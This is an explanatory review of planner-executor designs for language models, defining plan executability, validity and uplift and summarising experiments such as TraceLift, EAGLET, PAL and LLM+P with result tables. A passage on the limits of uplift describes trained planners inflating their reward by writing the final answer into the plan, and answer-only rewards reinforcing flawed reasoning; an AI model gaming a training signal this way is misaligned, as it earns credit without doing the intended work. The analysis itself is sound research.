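# Executable plans for language models: whether they make outputs more reliable, and how to measure executability

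## What it means for a plan to be executable

A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Developers use such models for long tasks, such as repairing software or running errands on websites. In many of their systems, one model writes a step-by-step plan, and a second model or an ordinary computer program carries it out. A plan is executable, roughly, if the second model or program can carry it out as written. Researchers disagree about whether executable plans make the final output more reliable, and about whether executability is the reason when they do. Most of the controlled experiments on these questions date from 2025 and 2026.

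A plan here is a list or structure of steps written before the task is carried out. The planner is the model that writes the plan. The executor is the model or program that receives the plan and produces the answer or the actions.

Commercial products already use one model to plan and another to execute. Claude Code, a coding tool from Anthropic, has an "opusplan" setting that uses the model Opus for planning and the model Sonnet for execution. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* describes a variant in which an advisor model writes a short plan, typically 400 to 700 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a cheaper model produces the full output. Part of the appeal is cost, since the expensive model writes very little.

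### The handoff

*Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple form of the handoff. The planner reads a mathematics or programming problem and writes out its reasoning, which serves as the plan. The executor receives the problem and the plan and produces the answer or the code, which an automatic checker marks right or wrong. The executor is frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, do not change, so any change in results comes from the plan. Because the executor also sees the problem, however, it could ignore the plan and try to solve the problem alone.

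Other executors have less freedom. The executor in *Plan-and-Patch* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has to carry out the steps in order. The executor in *RunAgent* (2026) works through a natural-language plan one step at a time, choosing for each step whether to use Python code, another tool or a language model. It checks the output and moves on when the step has succeeded or the permitted attempts have run out.

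A single model that reasons and answers in one pass may also write down steps, but it doesn't hand them off. It interprets its own vague steps and can change course halfway without anyone noticing that there was a plan. A handoff also lets an experimenter swap the plan while keeping everything else fixed. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compared three conditions with the same executor and coding tool: no plan, a plan the executor had written in an earlier turn (at most eight steps, with no code changes yet), and a plan from a stronger model. The planner and the executor can therefore be the same model, as long as the plan exists as a separate piece of text before the work begins.

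Splitting the work between a planner and an executor does not automatically improve results. Han and colleagues also had their trained mathematics planners write the reasoning and the answer themselves, with no executor. The planner built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 70.2% alone and 69.2% with the frozen executor. Planners built on two other small models scored slightly higher with the executor, by a point or less.

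### Five questions about one plan

A shop has three orders, of $40, $60 and $80, and owes a refund of 10% on each order above $50. The refund is $6 plus $8, or $14. A planner might write:

1. Pick out the orders above $50.
2. Work out 10% of each order picked out.
3. Add the amounts.

Asking whether this plan "works" could mean any of the following, and the answers need not agree:

- Can a reader split it into steps without guessing?
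- Is each step possible when the executor reaches it?
- Does the executor follow it?
- Does it reach the goal?
- Does it help, compared with having no plan?

A plan is parseable if a reader can split it into separate steps, with their inputs and order, without guessing. The refund plan easily meets this standard. Kumar and colleagues go further and give every step an action, its arguments and an expected observation. In a crafting game, for example, a step consists of "fetch", "4 sand" and the expected reply "Got 4 sand". They trained two planners to write in this format. All 234 plans from each planner passed the format checks, but when the executor ran them, it achieved the goal in 44.0% or 45.5% of household tasks, depending on the planner, and in 63% or 66% of crafting tasks.

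Whether each step is possible is an older question. Automated planning, a branch of computer science that long predates language models, has exact definitions for it. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, reproduce them from the literature on PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems. Take a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ and a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where s₀ is the situation at the start. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which change the state. The plan is executable if, for every i from 0 to n−1:

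- the preconditions of aᵢ hold in sᵢ, and
- sᵢ₊₁ is what remains of sᵢ after removing the facts that aᵢ makes false (its delete effects) and adding the facts that it makes true (its add effects), along with any changes to numerical quantities.

Opening a fridge, for instance, deletes "the fridge is closed" and adds "the fridge is open". An executable plan produces exactly one such sequence of states, called its trace. The plan is valid if and only if it is executable and the goal G holds in the final state sₙ. We call this strict property "formally executable" because "executable" also has a looser everyday sense.

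In the refund plan nothing gets deleted, and each step supplies what the next one needs:

| Step | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the orders above $50 | The three order amounts | A list: $60, $80 |
| Work out 10% of each order picked out | A list of orders | Two amounts: $6, $8 |
| Add the amounts | Amounts to add | A total: $14 |

Now put the same steps in a different order:

1. Add the amounts.
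2. Work out 10% of each order picked out.
3. Pick out the orders above $50.

This version is just as parseable, and no single step is wrong. But s₀ contains three orders and no refund amounts, so the first step's precondition fails and there is no s₁. The plan is not formally executable and therefore not valid. A program that checks preconditions would stop there, but a language model might well rearrange the steps without comment and answer $14.

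Whether a plan is valid depends on how the goal is written. If the goal is only "there is a total", a plan that adds up the wrong amounts counts as valid. To exclude that plan, the goal has to be "the total is 10% of each order above $50". The same problem can arise with a formalizer, a language model that translates a problem into a formal language for a separate solver. If the translation omits the $50 threshold, the solver may return a plan that is valid for the translation but not for the original problem.

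A plan can be formally executable without being valid. One of the models that Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn trained wrote plans for two kinds of problem that were absent from its training, and 100% of those plans were executable but 0% were valid.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) uses definitions of the same form to sort failures. When a model is asked for a complete plan for a solvable task and fails, the paper records exactly one cause: malformed output, a violated precondition, a goal not reached, or a false claim that no plan exists. The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of convention. For example, a step that names a nonexistent object counts as malformed output, though one could equally call it an impossible step. The paper also notes that an agent can reach the goal after taking an illegal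 action, which a check of the end result alone would miss.

### Followable plans

The formal definitions assume that everyone knows what each action does. This isn't guaranteed for plans in ordinary English, so it also matters whether a plan is followable, meaning that a given model can carry it out as written, without making decisions that the plan should have specified. Whether a plan is followable depends on the model as well as the plan. Most models can follow "Pick out the orders above $50", but a weaker one might need the comparison spelled out for each order.

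A plan is underspecified if it leaves out a decision, quantity or condition the executor needs, such as the threshold in a refund plan. A plan has competing directions if it contains two or more incompatible ways forward and doesn't choose between them. For example, a refund plan might allow both 10% of each order and a flat $10.

Han and colleagues give a real example of the former. The task was to write a function that counts vowels, with y counting only at the end of a word. The untrained planner tended to cover the ordinary vowels but omit the rule about y, so the executor might or might not apply it. A planner they trained only on whether the final code passed its tests sometimes made a different error. It included y among the ordinary vowels and also described a separate adjustment for a final y, so an executor following the plan could count the same letter twice.

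Executability is the general name for being parseable, formally executable and followable. Reaching the goal is not part of it, and neither is helping.

### Why the answer does not reveal the plan

Suppose the planner misses the threshold and writes a plan to take all three orders, work out 10% of each, and add the amounts. Every step is clear and possible, so the plan is fully executable and gives $4 + $6 + $8 = $18. It is still not valid, because it ignores the threshold.

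An executor that sees the question as well as the plan notices the $50 rule, ignores the plan, solves the problem afresh and answers $14. A second executor follows each step of the plan correctly and answers $18. Grading by the final answer would make the same plan look good in the first case and bad in the second. It would also rank the first executor above the second, which is the wrong order if the goal is an executor that follows instructions.

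Some designers want the executor to follow a flawed plan. *BEAGLE* (2026) is a system for imitating learners, who make mistakes. Its planning component issues a directive, and its executor writes code to match. The executor follows flawed directives instead of overriding them with better fixes, even though it has full access to the code and the error messages. In a refund system, following a flawed plan this way would cost the shop $4.

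Plan adherence, the share of a plan's steps that the executor completes, separates the two cases. It is 100% for the executor that answered $18 and much lower for the one that answered $14. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measures adherence because final success cannot distinguish an agent that departed from its plan from one that faithfully carried out a poor plan. The paper also scores the plan's quality separately and checks whether the steps happened in the declared order. An executor that rearranged the impossible refund plan would complete all three steps and have perfect adherence, but the order check would show that it hadn't followed the plan as written.

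Uplift measures whether a plan helps. It is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without it. Han and colleagues estimate it by running the frozen executor K times with the planner's reasoning R on a problem P, and K times with the reasoning left out:

uplift = (successes with R) / K − (successes without R) / K

Uplift lies between −1 and 1. Suppose an executor, given only the refund question, answers $14 in seven runs out of ten. If the good plan raises this to ten out of ten, the uplift is 0.3. If the executor follows the all-orders plan, it never answers $14, and the uplift is −0.7. If it ignores the plan, the uplift is about zero whether the plan is good or bad. A valid plan can also have zero uplift if the executor would have answered correctly without it. So low uplift alone is not evidence of a defective plan, and uplift is meaningful only for a particular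 executor.

### An early case: household plans in 2022

Early work on language models showed a gap between plans that run and plans that are right. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked models to break household tasks such as "make breakfast" into steps for VirtualHome, a simulated home with 42 basic actions. For the basic comparison, they gave each model one example task with its plan and no further training.

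"Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners" counts a plan as executable if it is syntactically correct, uses only permitted actions and recognizable objects, and respects the environment's constraints at every step. For example, the agent cannot take milk from a fridge before opening it. The paper averages executability over 88 tasks and seven simulated homes. It measures correctness separately, by having ten annotators answer yes or no to whether the steps would complete the task.

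| Source of the plans | Executable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 39.40% | 29.25% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 18.07% | 64.87% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 7.79% | 77.86% |
| Codex, 12 billion, with translated steps | 78.57% | 54.88% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, with translated steps | 73.05% | 66.13% |
| Human-written plans | 100.00% | 70.05% |

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues describe the plans of small models such as GPT-2 as highly executable but mostly not correct. "Highly" is relative, since the best score among the models they used without training or translation was 39.40%. Most of the executable plans from small models ignored the task and repeated the example, which was executable but belonged to a different task. GPT-2's plans were also short, at about four steps compared with nearly ten for GPT-3, and a shorter plan has fewer preconditions to violate.

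Annotators judged GPT-3's plans correct more often than plans written by people, but fewer than 8% of GPT-3's plans would run. The correctness comparison somewhat favors GPT-3, because the people had to write their plans in a restrictive graphical interface, while the model could write freely.

The "translated" rows give results for the remedy the researchers tried. Each time the planner proposed a step, a second model replaced it with whichever of 47,522 permitted actions was closest in meaning, and the planner continued from there. The researchers also chose an example similar to the task. Executability rose about fourfold for Codex and ninefold for GPT-3, while correctness fell by 10 and 12 percentage points. Some of the loss came from compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which have no good single equivalent, and some from plans that stopped too early because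 the simulator lacked an action the task required.

These models are obsolete, and their scores don't indicate how well current models perform. The correctness scores are also a looser measure than a validity check, because annotators sometimes accepted plans that skipped obvious actions, such as GPT-2's one-step plan for "Go to sleep", which was "Go to bed".

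## The view that a plan is worth what an executor can do with it

The household experiments of 2022 scored plans separately on whether they would run and whether they looked correct. Rather than choose between these standards, some researchers think developers should train and judge planners by uplift, meaning how much the plans help an executor.

### The argument

The argument starts from a weakness in how models are usually trained to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-reward ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, because a program can easily check the answer. But a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, and training then reinforces that reasoning too.

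Correct answers with flawed reasoning seem to be common, at least in small models. According to *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 26.28% of the correct responses in a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, contained flawed reasoning. Another language model, Claude, judged the reasoning, so the exact share is uncertain. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studies an extreme form, the "miracle step", where a solution jumps to the right answer without a supporting derivation. Rewarding solutions for meeting a rubric (a list of grading criteria) cut miracle steps by 71% and beat training that rewarded only the final answer on four mathematics benchmarks.

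A flawed derivation does little harm if nobody uses it, but in a handoff the executor has to work from it. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, point out that a capable executor can finish a task despite a poor plan by planning for itself. The poor plan then earns a high reward. The refund plan that omits the $50 threshold could earn full marks this way.

The proposed remedy is to freeze the executor and reward the planner for how much its plans improve the executor's results, as Han and colleagues do. In *Policy-Guided Stepwise Action Planning for Controllable LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) also freeze the executor and credit any improvement to the planning.

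When the executor is frozen, a gain in its score can be attributed to the planner, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. The planner that Zhou and colleagues trained picks one action at a time from a list that includes "problem analysis" and "verification", and the frozen executor carries it out. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a 7-billion-parameter executor scored 92.04% with the trained planner, about 7.5 points more than the 84.51% it scored when the permitted actions were chosen at random. However, the same executor scored 91.28% with no planner and a prompt containing worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. On MATH, a harder set, it scored 76.60% with the planner and 78.84% with a plain instruction to reason step by step. Zhou and colleagues suspect that cutting a long derivation into separate steps disrupts it.

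### How TraceLift scores a plan

Han and colleagues' training method, TraceLift, uses the planner, the frozen executor and a reward model, which is trained to score plans.

They built the reward model first, starting with 6,000 problems that had good reference reasoning, half from GSM8K and half from a programming collection. A language model made several flawed copies of each piece of reasoning, each with a small planted error such as an arithmetic slip or a missing edge case. A language-model judge then scored the originals and the copies on five criteria, which for mathematics were understanding of the problem, strategy, coherence, calculation, and support for the answer. The reward model learned to predict these scores from only the problem and the reasoning, without access to the answer or any test results.

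The reward model scored the reference above a flawed copy in 99.15% of pairs on mathematics problems kept out of its training. The researchers planted the test errors in the same way as the training errors, so errors that a planner makes by itself may be harder to spot.

Training the planner then repeats the following steps:

1. The planner writes several plans for one problem.
2. The frozen executor answers the problem using each plan, and an automatic checker marks the answer 1 or 0.
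3. To estimate uplift, the executor tries the problem K times with the plan and K times without it. In the main experiments K is 3.
4. The reward model gives the plan a rubric score from 0 to 1.
5. The program computes the plan's reward: 0.5 × (checker's result) + 0.5 × (rubric score × uplift).
6. The planner's weights change so that plans with above-average rewards for that problem become more likely.

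Suppose the answer passes the check and the plan has a rubric score of 0.9. The executor succeeds in two runs out of three with the plan and one out of three without it, so the uplift is 1/3. The reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 1/3) = 0.65. Changing one or two of these numbers shows how the parts interact:

| Checker | Rubric score | Success with plan | Success without | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
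| Pass | 0.9 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.65 |
| Pass | 0.3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.55 |
| Pass | 0.9 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Pass | 0.9 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.35 |
| Pass | 0.3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| Fail | 0.9 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.15 |

A well-reasoned plan earns no extra reward if it leaves the executor's success rate unchanged. If a plan lowers that rate, a high rubric score makes the penalty larger. Han and colleagues intend this, since a plausible plan that misleads the executor is worse than useless. But it also means a clumsy harmful plan is penalized less than an equally harmful polished one.

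### What measuring uplift adds

The mathematics in the TraceLift paper's appendix shows that TraceLift and answer-only training both rank plans by uplift.

Let q be the executor's chance of success with a given plan, q₀ its chance without one, and m the rubric score. The uplift is u = q − q₀. On average, the TraceLift reward is

0.5q + 0.5m(q − q₀) = 0.5q₀ + 0.5(1 + m)u

Training only compares plans for the same problem, which all have the same q₀, so the term 0.5q₀ drops out. The rest is proportional to (1 + m)u, the uplift multiplied by a number between 1 and 2. The average answer-only reward is q = q₀ + u, and q₀ drops out here too, leaving u. Answer-only training with a frozen executor therefore already favors the plans with the most uplift.

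TraceLift's contribution is to weight a plan's improvement to the executor's success rate by the quality of the plan's reasoning. Suppose an executor succeeds a third of the time alone. Plan A raises this to 67% and has a rubric score of 0.3. Plan B raises it to 60% and has a rubric score of 0.9. Answer-only training favors A. TraceLift multiplies each improvement by one plus the rubric score, so it favors B, because 1.9 × 0.27 is larger than 1.3 × 0.33. The success rate without a plan matters only because the rubric score multiplies the difference.

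The uplift estimates are also very noisy. With K = 3, the standard deviation of an estimate can be as high as 0.41, while the average uplift during training was about 0.03 in the first 100 steps and between 0.07 and 0.08 later. A single estimate is therefore almost useless for judging a plan, and the planner can learn only from the pattern over many estimates.

### Results against answer-only training

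Han and colleagues trained planners from three model families, each with a frozen executor from the same family. They tested on four programming and four mathematics benchmarks, without the reward model or the uplift estimates. The scores below are percentages, averaged over the benchmarks in each domain.

| Planner | Domain | Untrained | Answer-only | TraceLift | TraceLift's gain over answer-only |
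|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 50.49 | 52.28 | 54.89 | 2.61 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Code | 25.81 | 32.49 | 34.45 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 64.74 | 65.88 | 68.32 | 2.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 46.51 | 64.72 | 69.23 | 4.51 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Math | 12.74 | 22.13 | 23.82 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | Math | 71.20 | 71.50 | 72.34 | 0.84 |

The consistency of the gains is more persuasive than the size of any one of them. TraceLift beat answer-only training on all eight benchmarks with all three model families. Its plans were also shorter on average in the one case where the researchers measured length, so wordiness doesn't explain the difference. But the table only compares planners with each other. It doesn't include the executor's score without a plan, so it doesn't show how much the plans help in total.

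TraceLift's largest gain, for Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics, is also its most fragile. Much of it comes from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, where the score rose from 68.67% to 89.67%. Han and colleagues trained these planners with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights and trains only those. When they trained all the weights instead, answer-only training reached 83.67% on SVAMP, and TraceLift's overall lead in mathematics fell from 4.51 points to 1.78. Its lead in code held up better, at 2.36 points. However, training all the weights with the answer-only reward scored higher in code (57.90%) than TraceLift with LoRA (54.89%), so the choice of reward mattered less there than how much of the planner they trained.

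To find out which parts of the reward matter, the researchers retrained the Qwen2.5-7B code planner with parts removed or replaced:

| Reward | Average code score |
|---|---|
| Checker only (answer-only) | 52.28% |
| Checker + rubric score, without uplift | 51.55% |
| Rubric score × uplift, without the checker | 52.69% |
| Full reward, with a prompted judge instead of the reward model | 51.54% |
| Full reward | 54.89% |

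Adding a rubric score that doesn't depend on the executor did not help. This fits the view, since a coherent plan can still omit details the executor needs. Removing the checker lowered performance by 2.2 points, probably because an executor can still fail most of the time with a plan that improves its chance of success.

The prompted judge was an ordinary language model that scored plans directly from the rubric, and it gave 573 of 600 plans a perfect score. If m is nearly constant, (1 + m)u ranks plans almost exactly as u does, so the planner using this judge should have matched the answer-only planner, but it scored 0.74 points lower. Differences of less than a point in this table are therefore weak evidence of a real effect, and this includes the apparent harm from adding a rubric without uplift.

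The effect of the number of executor runs, K, is a harder problem for this view. The full reward gave 53.75% with K = 1, 54.89% with K = 3 and 53.18% with K = 5. More runs make the uplift estimate more accurate, so if accurate uplift were the source of the improvement, K = 5 should have done at least as well as K = 3. On HumanEval, one of the code benchmarks, the K = 5 planner scored 67.07%, below the untrained planner's 68.90%. Han and colleagues suggest that averaging over more runs flattens useful contrasts between plans. Variation between training runs would also explain the drop. The gain over answer-only training is 2.61 points with K = 3, the best setting, and 0.90 with K = 5.

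### EAGLET and longer tasks

Si and colleagues apply the same idea to tasks that take many actions. Their method, EAGLET, trains planners for three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). The planner writes one plan before the task begins. The executor receives it with the instructions, then acts step by step, seeing the result of each action.

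The planner starts by imitating good plans. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Think, wrote candidate plans by summarizing successful runs. Two executors then tried each task with and without the plan. The "novice" was Llama-3.1-8B, and the "expert" was the same model after reinforcement learning on these environments. The researchers threw out any plan that made either executor do worse.

Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward called executor capability gain. For each executor, the gain is

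(1 + α)^(n − m) if the executor completes more of the task with the plan, and 0 otherwise

where n is the number of steps the executor took without the plan, m is the number it took with the plan, and α is 0.2. The planner's reward is the novice's gain plus the expert's gain, plus one point for correct formatting.

Suppose the novice fails a household task after 30 steps without a plan and completes it in 20 steps with one. The novice's gain is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. If the expert completes the task with and without the plan, its gain is 0, even if the plan saved it ten steps. The gain can't go below zero, so a plan that makes an executor fail gets the same score as one that changes nothing, whereas TraceLift would penalize the harmful plan.

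Si and colleagues tested the plans on the two executors used in training and on others that weren't. The scores are average task rewards across the three environments, out of 100.

| Executor | Without a plan | With EAGLET's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the novice) | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after reinforcement learning (the expert) | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 88.1 |

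This is better evidence than TraceLift's results that plans are useful, because it includes executors working without a plan. The benefit carried over to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which are stronger than the planner and come from a different developer. With a plan, GPT-5 also needed fewer steps in ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, averaging 9.4 instead of 11.4. But stronger executors gained less. GPT-5 improved by 3.6 points and the novice by 19.9.

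The choice of executor matters during training as well. Si and colleagues retrained the planner with different rewards and tested each version on ALFWorld, with GPT-4.1 as the executor:

| Planner's training | Score |
|---|---|
| No planner | 75.5 |
| Imitation only | 79.6 |
| Imitation, then gain for the expert only | 80.0 |
| Imitation, then the novice's completion rate with the plan | 81.5 |
| Imitation, then gain for the novice only | 82.7 |
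| Imitation, then gain for both | 84.0 |

With the same novice executor, rewarding gain instead of completion raised the score by 1.2 points, though part of that increase may come from the bonus for saving steps. Replacing the novice with the expert lowered the score by 2.7 points and removed nearly all the benefit of reinforcement learning. If an executor usually succeeds without a plan, there are few tasks on which a plan can earn credit. On the remaining tasks, a chance failure in the run without a plan can make a useless plan look helpful. Using both executors worked best, but adding a third executor of intermediate ability lowered the score to 83.4.

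One of the paper's examples shows how a plan can get credit for luck. The task was to put a hot cup in a cabinet. Without a plan, GPT-4.1 heated a mug, put it away, declared the task complete, and repeated this until it ran out of steps. EAGLET's plan began with a search for a cup on the countertops and then, if necessary, in the sink. With this plan, GPT-4.1 still picked up a mug from the countertop, heated it and put it in a cabinet. It then moved to the sink, which it described as a neutral location, found two cups there, and started over with one of them. It finished in 16 steps. Si and colleagues present this as evidence that the plan was adaptive. But GPT-4.1 had skipped the part of the plan that would have led it to a cup, and the reward formula would still give the plan full credit for the success.

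### Executors that already know what to do

Plans and advice help most when they supply something the executor lacks. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to advise larger ones whose weights they couldn't change, rewarding the small models only for the larger model's results. On translation into English from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, advice raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8. The same advisor raised GPT-5's score only from 46.2 to 47.8, since GPT-5 already did nearly as well as a human expert (51.6). On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a trained advisor gave GPT-4o mini no significant improvement, and the paper concludes that the advisor had nothing left to teach it.

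Advice can also make an executor less accurate. On a set of tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone and 52.0% with advice from an untrained advisor. Training the advisor on the executor's results raised the score with advice to 76.8%, and the same trained advisor raised the score of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, from 67.2% to 85.6%. These effects are large, but the test set had only 25 problems. The executor also drafted an answer before it received the advice, so the advice worked more like a review than a plan.

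Freezing the executor can also limit how much it improves. Asawa and colleagues compared advising a Qwen2.5-7B executor with training it directly on the translation task. Advice raised the executor's score from 31.17 to 38.98, while direct training raised it to 42.38. Advising therefore makes most sense when the developer can't change the executor, as with models sold only through an online service.

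Newer work supports the claim that the quality of advice depends on which executor receives it. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an executor that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identifier when it books. Advice to look up the identifier fixes this error. More detailed advice about searching may be just as correct, but it describes what the executor already does. Training an advisor to give such advice wastes effort and can make its other advice worse.

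Their method tries to pick out the advice that matters without extra executor runs. After a failed or imperfect attempt, a separate model proposes corrections to the advice. The advisor then estimates how probable the executor's recorded response was with the original advice and without it. If the two estimates are close, the advice probably made little difference at that point, and training skips the correction. (Cases where the advisor had stayed silent are exempt, because there is no advice to remove.)

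On BFCL-v3, a benchmark for using software tools, the results with two frozen executors were:

| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Untrained | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| Trained on final results only | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Also trained on randomly chosen corrections | 62.9% | 60.6% |
| Also trained on selected corrections | 67.8% | 63.1% |

Selecting corrections by their apparent effect on the executor improved results by 4.9 and 2.5 points over selecting the same number at random. This is good evidence that an advisor learns more from advice that changes behavior than from advice that is merely correct. However, the advisor gives advice before each of the executor's responses, while a planner that writes one plan at the start can't react to what the executor does.

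The trained advisors also helped executors from the other model family, but less than advisors trained for those executors did. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that transfer doesn't replace training for a specific executor. If an executor is updated often, its planner may need retraining to keep the full benefit.

### The limits of uplift as a training signal

The original reason for judging plans by uplift was that correct answers can hide bad reasoning. Uplift has the same problem, because it is the difference between two rates of correct answers. If a plan reaches the right result through a bad argument and the executor copies the result, the uplift is high. In TraceLift, only the rubric score guards against this.

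A planner can also raise uplift by solving the problem itself. Several of the mathematics plans that Han and colleagues present as successes already contain the final answer. One gives a runner's speed as 60/6 = 10, and another gives 99² + 99 + 1 = 9901, which leaves the executor little to do except copy the number. The code rubric has a criterion against giving away the finished program, but the mathematics rubric has no equivalent.

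Other examples look more like real improvements in executability. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the untrained planner tended to suggest the textbook recursive definition, which is correct but too slow to pass the stricter tests. TraceLift's planner instead specified a loop that keeps updating the last two values, which settles a decision the executor might otherwise get wrong. Uplift can rise either because a plan is easier to follow or because it contains the answer, so a rise is not by itself evidence that plans have become more executable.

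The mathematics planners' results without an executor raise a related doubt about whether TraceLift mainly taught planners to write for another model. If it did, its advantage over answer-only training should shrink when the planners work alone.

| Planner | TraceLift's gain with the executor | TraceLift's gain alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.51 points | 4.57 points |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.69 points | 0.67 points |
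| Qwen3-4B | 0.84 points | 0.32 points |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the TraceLift planner's advantage didn't shrink at all without the executor. It scored 70.19% alone, and the answer-only planner scored 65.62%. This counts against the idea that plan quality matters only when another model reads the plan. The simplest explanation is that the planner became better at mathematics, which also improved its plans. For the other two models, more than half of the advantage disappeared without the executor, as one would expect if they had learned something specific to the handoff. But those differences are about a point or less.

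The test is also weak because each executor came from the same family as its planner, and a planner needs to learn little about an executor that is nearly a copy of itself. EAGLET's gains with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 show that plans can help quite different executors, but those gains could have come from clearer instructions or from knowledge of the environment that the planner picked up in training.

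## The view that only plans run by a program are reliable

Even when a planner is trained on uplift, a language model still carries out the plan, and that model may skip a step, reinterpret it or get the arithmetic wrong. Some researchers would rather remove this source of error. If the plan is a computer program, or a problem description that a solver can read, ordinary software can carry it out exactly as written, so any remaining errors are in the plan itself.

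### The argument

The refund plan fits on one line of Python:

`refund = sum(0.10 * x for x in [40, 60, 80] if x > 50)`

This line gives $14 on every run, or $18 on every run if the planner omits `if x > 50`. A language model could give either answer from either plan.

The case for having a program run the plan gets stronger as plans get longer. Suppose a language model carries out each step correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It completes a two-step plan without error 81% of the time, but a six-step plan only 53%. If a planner can write the same six steps as a correct program 95% of the time, the program is the better choice.

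However, this result reverses if the language model executes each step accurately enough. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it completes all six steps 99.4% of the time and outperforms the program. Whether the view is right therefore depends on whether models more often carry out a good plan badly or write a bad plan because it has to be formal.

### Early versions, 2022 and 2023

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning in ordinary words before it answers. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the model Codex write a Python program instead, which a Python interpreter ran. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the programs scored 72.0% and chain of thought scored 65.6%. When the researchers replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, the programs fell to 61.2% and chain of thought to 23.1%. In 16 of the 25 cases they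 examined, the reasoning in words was nearly the same for both versions of the question, so the plan was mostly intact and the arithmetic was wrong.

Other researchers soon extended the idea beyond arithmetic. Faithful Chain-of-Thought (2023), covered in *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), has the model translate a question into a formal language and leaves the answer to a separate problem-solving stage. *Logic-LM* (2023) does the same for logic puzzles. It guarantees faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct", a condition that applies to all these methods.

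In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to planning. GPT-4 described each problem in PDDL, and a classical planning program searched for a solution. On 20 block-stacking tasks, this method found the shortest possible plan 90% of the time. GPT-4 alone found the shortest plan 15% of the time, and a correct plan of any length 30% of the time.

GPT-4 did only part of the formal work, though. A human expert had already written the domain file, which defines every action with its preconditions and effects, and GPT-4 also received one worked example. Without the example, the method solved no tasks in any of the seven domains. In one of these failed attempts, GPT-4 invented the term "empty" and did not state that a block was on the table. Even with the example, the method solved no tasks in a floor-painting domain.

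### Arithmetic with more steps

Liu and Ran (2026) give evidence in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* that the advantage grows with the length of a plan. They generated 2,000 word problems with two to six operations (addition, subtraction and multiplication) on numbers of three to six digits. Longer numbers make the calculation harder and extra operations make the plan harder, so varying the two separately helps show which of these difficulties a program reduces.

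One comparison used three copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, all trained on the same 1,353 questions. One copy learned to write solutions in words, one in Python, and one in Lean, a language designed for computer-checked mathematics. Software ran the programs. The test had 500 questions with six-digit numbers, 100 for each number of operations.

| Operations | Chain of thought | Python | Lean |
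|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 100% | 98% |
| 3 | 49% | 100% | 98% |
| 4 | 46% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 17% | 93% | 96% |
| 6 | 11% | 87% | 86% |

All 500 Python programs ran, so the 25 wrong answers came from mistakes in what the programs were written to calculate. This fits the argument well, because execution errors disappeared and the remaining errors became more common as the plans got longer. Python and Lean also performed about equally, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come from a feature of either language.

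But the comparison changes two things. The programs are formal, and an interpreter does their arithmetic, while the chain-of-thought model has to multiply six-digit numbers unaided. Giving that model a calculator might have closed much of the gap. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for letting software calculate, but less so for writing the whole plan in code.

Liu and Ran's main experiment compared Lean with chain of thought at three model sizes. Lean's average lead was 29.5 percentage points with 0.6 billion parameters, 44.1 with 1.7 billion and 47.8 with 8 billion. The limit was 256 tokens for solutions in words and 384 for Lean programs, which may have cut off some of the longer solutions in words. With the 8-billion model, chain of thought's score fell by about 7 points with each added digit, while Lean's did not fall.

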